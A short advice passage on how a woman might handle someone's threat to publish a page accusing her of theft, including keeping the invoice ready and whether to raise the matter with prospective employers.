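If nothing happens on Friday, she doesn't need to keep reminding people. The effect of her message will fade over the following weeks, but her manager will still have the invoice. If the agent renews its threat, she can send two lines repeating what the money bought. If the page appears, she should reply at once, including to the people she warned, because some of them will have forgotten the details.

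She can't prepare future employers until she applies to them. Once the page shows up in searches for her name, she could raise it herself at the end of an interview and offer the invoice before anyone looks her up. That would make sense if the employer is likely to search, as one hiring for payroll might be. If the employer probably won't search, she would be risking a job offer by mentioning an accusation of theft they might never have seen.
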